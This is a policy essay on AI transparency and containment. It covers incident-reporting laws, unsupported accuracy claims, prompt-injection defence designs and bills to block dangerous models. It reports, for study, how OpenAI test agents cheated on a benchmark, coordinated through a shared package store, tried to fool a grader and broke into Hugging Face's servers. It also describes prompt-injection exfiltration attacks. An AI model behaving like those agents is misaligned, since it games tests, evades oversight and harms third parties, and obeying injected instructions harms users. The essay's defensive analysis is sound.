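The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 looks like the kind of event these laws were meant to reveal. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a message board that they could use to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. But an official at California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

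*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack probably did not meet all of these conditions.

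A developer may be unable to tell whether a model was deceptive until someone has investigated. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to produce this information, so the law shouldn't require the developer to have it before reporting. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced dangerous capabilities or expose a security failure. A report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, so a wider duty would not be a heavy burden.

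OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily and let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days of activity, starting well after OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess how effective the company's safeguards were. The public therefore learned much more about what the agents did than about what OpenAI could have done to stop them, which a court would need to know to judge how careful the company was.

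A company that voluntarily discloses an incident also risks being sued over it. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. The state may well be right, and candour after an incident shouldn't protect a company from liability for causing it. But requiring every developer to report incidents would remove the advantage of keeping quiet.

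*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a first step. Legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait, so the law makes companies produce evidence on which to base later rules. The report accepts that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. On 18 November the governor's office recommended wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations are not yet law.

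### Promises without evidence

A developer can mislead people about a system's limits by claiming too much as well as by saying too little. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sold software that summarised patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and at least four major hospitals gave it patient data. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was likely inaccurate and may have deceived the hospitals. The two sides settled in September 2024.

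The theorems do not rule out such a low rate, particularly for a system that summarises a document it has been given, but the rate would be difficult to prove. By the calculation used earlier for clean test records, the company would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors to support the claim with 95% confidence. At five minutes per summary, this would take clinicians 25,000 hours.

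The figure also depends on what counts as "severe". The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* reports that the company, Pieces, denied any wrongdoing, maintained that its rate was accurate and pointed out that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations in summaries of hospital records. That last point is fair, but the lack of a common system is also a reason for a company to publish its own definition, because a hospital can't interpret the rate without it.

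Pieces paid no fine, but the settlement requires that for five years, whenever it advertises such a figure, it explain what the figure means and how Pieces calculated it, unless an independent auditor's findings support the claim. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) adds that Pieces must tell customers about any "known, or reasonably knowable" limitations. Without the words "reasonably knowable", a company could keep its list of limitations short by not looking for any.

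The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took similar action in April 2025 against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that in independent tests on general text the tool was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. In both cases the authority objected because a number was unsupported, not because the product was imperfect.

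SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An impossibility theorem can make it harder for a developer to rely on that exception. Outside tests can't establish that a model has no backdoor, so a company that had only tested a model bought from someone else would struggle to show that it was reasonable to claim the model had none.

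### Systems that cannot do what they are sold for

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) uses the term "Impossible AI" for systems whose advertised task no system could perform, for reasons other than a theorem, engineering difficulty or cost. One example is software marketed as able to recognise criminality in a face. "Criminality" isn't a valid human trait, so the software has nothing to detect. Sexual orientation is real, but Sharma argues that nobody can read it from facial features. Faception, an Israeli company, claimed to identify terrorists from facial images and called its method "objective like blood testing".

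Sharma acknowledges that people dispute which systems belong in this category. Some researchers who criticise emotion recognition think that better data could fix it. But for systems that do belong, most disclosures are useless or misleading. Nobody can measure a failure rate for a trait that doesn't exist, because there are no correct answers to compare with. A bias audit could find that the software gives men and women the same scores, and buyers might take this as evidence that the scores mean something. Sharma warns that discussing such systems only in terms of fairness risks legitimising their premise. A few American states and cities require notices and bias audits for software that judges job applicants, which he considers very limited protection. The only adequate disclosure would be that the product doesn't work, and no seller will volunteer that. The EU has banned emotion recognition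 in workplaces and schools, with exceptions.

### How people respond to warnings

For products that work most of the time, a warning is useful only if it makes people rely less on the wrong answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* with 404 people who answered medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker, statistically insignificant effect.

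*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) found less benefit. In that study, 400 people worked on logic puzzles and estimation tasks, first without help and then with a language model's advice. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, while others saw uncertain passages highlighted or got advice that didn't state the answer outright. These measures reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. In both experiments, people saw the warnings for a single session, so the effect could easily be smaller for someone who sees the same warning every day.

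Flagging particular answers as doubtful should work better than a standing disclaimer, partly because it gives users fewer answers to check. Suppose 50 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are wrong. A disclaimer appears under all of them, so a user who takes it seriously has to check 1,000 answers to find the 50 errors. If the assistant instead flags 100 answers, and 40 of the errors are among them, she can find those 40 with 100 checks. The other 900 answers still contain 10 errors, a rate of about 1.1% compared with 5% overall, and the danger is that she will treat them as certain.

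### Who bears the burden

A warning leaves the checking to the user, who often can't do it, or can do it only by giving up the product's main benefit. WilmerHale quotes the Pieces agreement as stating that the company's products "are meant to be relied on by physicians". A doctor who has to reread the whole record to check a summary saves no time, and the patient never sees the warning.

American product law now gives warnings less weight, for similar reasons. A note to section 402A, the rule on defective products described earlier, let a seller who gave a warning assume that people would read and follow it. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, however, a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so, and can't rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk. The AI Act also puts design first and information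 last.

Under this approach, a disclaimer would not be enough if a company could check its summaries against their sources at a reasonable cost. If no safer design exists, a warning may be the best the company can do for users.

Some decisions belong with the user, because only she knows what is at stake. Two people may ask an assistant for the lethal dose of a drug, one because she is writing a crime novel and the other because her child has just swallowed some pills. The developer often can't tell them apart. An answer that is 90% likely to be right is good enough for the novelist, but the parent should call a doctor immediately. An assistant that declined every question on which it was less than 99.9% sure would be useless to the novelist and many others. If it instead answers and accurately states its confidence, each user can decide whether to rely on the answer.

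AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) makes the related argument that giving weight to warnings, as in *Walters*, encourages companies to be open about errors and journalists to verify what they read. That works for journalists, who have the skills and time to check. But a user who has been clearly warned can accept a risk only for herself, not on behalf of the person a false answer defames.

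### When publication helps attackers

Some details of a weakness are more useful to attackers than to users. The standard response in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the problem and publishes the details afterwards. According to Kierans and colleagues, liability in cybersecurity rests partly on this practice, together with continuous monitoring and a developer's duty to patch known flaws.

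The practice of telling the developer about a flaw before publishing it fits AI imperfectly. A jailbreak found in one company's model may work on several others, so the finder may have to tell all of their developers. A company can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded. And a complete fix may never exist, so if publication had to wait for one, the public might never learn of the problem. Setting a deadline for publication solves this better than requiring the company to repair the flaw first.

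The transparency laws also allow some secrecy. Under SB 53, a developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from January 2027 the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries. A customer comparing two models therefore won't learn from the summaries which developer had the incidents.

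Authorities can act only on reports that reach them. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of their unreleased models, because the federal government usually takes the lead on national security. Narayan (2026) proposes a secure channel between states that would use an existing platform for financial regulators, in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. Companies exposed to the same weakness also need early warning. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the attackers five days later.

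Secrecy has drawbacks too. Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts, including employees of competitors, identified many of the right questions about the Hugging Face attack from the public facts. Developers can usually publish how often a safeguard fails without publishing how to defeat it. For example, FAR.AI's estimate that an attacker could break the weakest model it tested for $58 is alarming enough to influence a buyer, but publishing it doesn't show anyone how to carry out the attack.

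## When must a system be contained or withheld?

Keeping a weakness secret gives a developer time but doesn't remove the weakness. A developer that can't rule out a failure can still limit the resulting harm by restricting the system's data, tools and permissions. If no such limit makes the remaining risk acceptable, the developer has to keep the system off the market.

### Limiting what a failure can do

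The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took this approach to prompt injection in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, one of its technical directors, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text and predicts what comes next, so it has no such boundary to enforce. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and, judging from how current models work rather than from a formal proof, thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

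The centre advises developers to assume that the attack will sometimes succeed, and to limit the model's actions with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Without those limits, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between two programmers that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't delete files from a company's server, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models).

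In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose six designs that put provable limits on AI agents. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they design agents that can't carry out arbitrary tasks. Once such an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The strictest design lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions but never see the results. A shop's chatbot, for example, might only be able to send a customer a link to her last order or to the password page. In a looser design, one model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a second model reads that text but has no tools.

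*L3M* (2026) describes a system in which the model that reads an untrusted page can return only one of three words fixed before it starts reading. Each reading gives the page at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the agent that acts, as long as nothing else about the exchange carries information. The page can still cause a wrong answer, but it can't pass on a new instruction. The limit fails if that agent also opens the page. The theorems about filters don't rule out guarantees of this kind, because they don't depend on recognising harmful text.

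### An email assistant with and without the power to send

Suppose a user asks her assistant to answer an email using information from her recent messages. The email comes from an attacker and contains a hidden instruction to look up confidential plans and include them in the reply.

If the assistant can read, send and delete freely, the attacker can use it to do almost anything the user could do with her mailbox. If it can only write drafts, no email leaves until she presses send. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hijacked assistant could hide the plans in the draft by encoding them in invisible characters.

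Removing an assistant's power to send data means closing every route out of the mailbox, including those that don't use email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, describes an attack that leaked data from ChatGPT's Mac app without sending an email. The app loaded an invisible image from the attacker's server, and the image's web address contained the user's data. An assistant that can display images from the web could leak the contents of a mailbox in the same way.

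The assistant can keep the ability to send email if it fixes its steps before it reads anything untrusted. To send today's schedule to the user's boss, it would commit to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change that address, though it can alter the text of the email. This protects the user less when she is replying to the attacker, because the email already goes to the attacker and changing its text is enough to leak the plans.

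| Design | What a hidden instruction can still do |
|---|---|
| Assistant sends and deletes freely | Almost anything the user could do with her mailbox |
| User approves each email | Hide data in text that looks harmless |
| Assistant fixes its steps before reading | Change the text and, in some plans, the recipients |
| Assistant only writes drafts, with no other route out | Distort a draft that the user may later send |

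How much these limits reduce an agent's usefulness depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to limit an email assistant little, because its steps should rarely depend on what a stranger has written. Other agents need to act on what they find as they work. *ATrust* (2026) tests a defence that adjusts the boundary of what an agent may trust as the task proceeds. Across ten test settings, between 0.18% and 4.48% of attacks succeeded, and in eight of them the agent did better at its original tasks than one with no defence. Some other defences let fewer attacks through but often made the agent much less useful. A developer that chooses the more flexible defence gets a measured failure rate instead of a guarantee, so it should be especially careful about actions that nobody can undo.

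Human approval is the usual safeguard for such actions, but it works badly when it is requested too often. If an assistant asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the user will see a malicious one about every 200 days. By then she will probably be approving requests without reading them. Developers should require approval only for rare, serious steps, such as making a payment or deleting an archive.

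They also have to choose the right steps. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it mistakenly exempted one. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent use that command to leak secret access keys.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows what can happen when such limits are incomplete. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs it from about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code. The test's makers estimate that roughly 30–40% of the programs can't be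 broken into that way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the secret codes, and could have submitted them for full marks. But they wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their records and reject any code obtained by cheating. They began looking for ways to fool this grader, and hoped that Hugging Face's systems held clues about how it worked.

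On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers. Over 90% of the agents that had been active on the message board before the attack joined in. Großmann quotes one agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that the agents that joined recognised the attack as outside their task.

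OpenAI's own technical report identifies several limits that were missing or too weak:

- OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, but the package store could reach the internet on the agents' behalf.
- Agents in separate tests used the same store, and until early July they also shared a single login, so separating their computers did not fully separate the agents.
- A security alert on 27 June led staff to agents that were misusing the store, but the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop the test.
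- The system that OpenAI now uses to monitor agents' reasoning was not running. OpenAI believes it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains the first two failures through established computer security principles. A system should check every request (including indirect ones), prevent information from flowing between parts meant to be separate, and give each part only the permissions it needs. OpenAI could have followed all three principles more closely, and no impossibility theorem prevented it from doing so.

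The agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in the package store. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but by the next day agents had found a new way to exchange messages. The position paper argues that the incident shows only that OpenAI's barriers were incomplete, not that sufficiently capable agents are impossible to contain. It accepts, though, that barriers are hard to get right when they rely on large, general-purpose services. A small program with a single job is easier to check, and sometimes a developer can prove that it is correct. Any one barrier may still have an unknown flaw, so it also makes sense to use several that don't depend on each other.

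### Staged release and withdrawal

Once OpenAI discovered its models' role, it could at least turn them off. It stopped the tests on 20 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything that used the main model's family, and had locked away the weights, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. The shutdown took nine days, even though the company had never released the model. A developer should therefore know in advance where all copies of a model are and who can stop them. OpenAI also slowed its development of frontier models while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

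Staged release depends on this ability to withdraw a model. The developer starts with a small group of users and expands only if the results are good enough, as Anthropic did with its browser extension. The assistant in the earlier example gives a billion answers a day, 1,000 of them harmful. If the developer limits the first stage to 100,000 answers a day, the assistant will give a harmful answer about once every ten days, so the developer may learn of the problem after it has harmed a few people instead of thousands. Small stages are much less likely to reveal rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in a billion answers would probably not appear even if this first stage lasted a year.

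### Releasing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can release a corrected version later, but it can't recall or patch the copies people have already downloaded. It also can't monitor how people use those copies or cut off a dangerous user. Anyone who runs a copy can leave out the developer's filters and can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

The developer therefore has to finish its safety work before release. It has to show either that the model can't cause serious harm even if users remove every safeguard they can, or that the model adds little to what people can already do with other public models. If the developer can show neither, it shouldn't publish the weights, though it may still be able to offer the model through its own servers.

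Open weights also have benefits, as Hugging Face's response to the attack shows. Its security team first tried to analyse the attack logs with Anthropic's Claude models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish the victim's investigators from attackers. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. Developers of closed models could reduce this problem by giving verified security teams wider access, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for it.

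### The argument for a halt

Some critics of AI argue that certain properties matter so much that nobody should deploy a system without a guarantee of them. Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the 2021 survey of impossibility results, argues in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) that nobody has shown that advanced AI can be controlled, and that nobody should build it without such a proof. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt, regards human extinction from AI as a real possibility. In a 2026 statement that Großmann quotes, it says that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved alignment. Aguirre would require extensive guarantees of safety and controllability only for the most capable and dangerous systems, but he would require them before development as well as before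 deployment. He would also put hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI.

These arguments assume that a system that could end human life needs a safety guarantee, and that nobody can give one. The alignment theorems don't prove the second assumption, because they rule out a general method of verification but leave open proofs about particular systems. Still, nobody has such a proof for an advanced general system today, which is enough to support a halt for now. How long the halt would last depends on what counts as solving alignment. If solving alignment means proving that no AI system will ever cause a catastrophe in any situation, MIRI's temporary halt could easily become permanent.

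Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that before releasing a system, its developer should have to show that it will not cross certain red lines, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers. OpenAI's agents broke into other computers in July. Medicines regulators already put this burden of proof on the manufacturer, which must have strong evidence that a drug is safe, but not certainty, before selling it. If strong evidence that the risk is very low could also satisfy Russell's requirement, no theorem would make it impossible to meet.

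The main reply to the stricter versions is that no technology is guaranteed to be safe. Planes crash and vaccines occasionally injure people, yet most people accept them because the risks are small and the benefits large. Supporters of a halt can answer that extinction, unlike a plane crash, would leave nobody to learn from it. This is a good reason to tolerate far less risk, but it doesn't show that the risk has to be zero. If releasing a system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 800,000. That would be a powerful argument against releasing it, even for someone who doesn't demand a guarantee of safety.

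Delay can also do harm. Suppose waiting a year would cause 100,000 deaths, for example by delaying medical discoveries. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save more lives than it lost on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 80,000. Whether it would do so depends on what researchers could learn in a year and whether rival developers would also stop. Nobody has reliable figures for either. The calculation suggests that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify a delay that causes many deaths. It gives no reason to withhold a system that has no realistic way of causing extinction, which is probably true of a drafting assistant with few permissions.

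### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations for advanced AI, and none would override stronger state laws. None has been passed. An earlier Senate draft also included a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies, but it would have overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

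The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version in July. It would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about that version, adds that developers would have had to report incidents, including some that caused no harm, within 72 hours. Trahan has since revised the bill, which sets no binding federal safety standards.

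Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach into law. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies so the government could gather its own evidence. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

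| Proposal | Main evidence | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Evaluations; in the July version, also independent audits and transparency reports | Developer can release the model |
| MONITOR | Evaluations that satisfy the regulator before release | Developer can't release the model |
| SAFE AI | Evaluations, with government evaluators inside the company | Developer can release the model |

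The last column matters because the evidence will often be inconclusive. MONITOR comes closest to Russell's view, since the developer bears the consequences of any doubt. But a slow or overcautious regulator could hold back useful models without having to show that they are dangerous.

A rule about release would also miss some dangers. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a duty to get approval before release would not have covered it. Government evaluators inside the company might have seen the June alert and pressed for an end to the test. But the decision before release is crucial for a model with open weights, because a later order to withdraw it would leave the downloaded copies in use.
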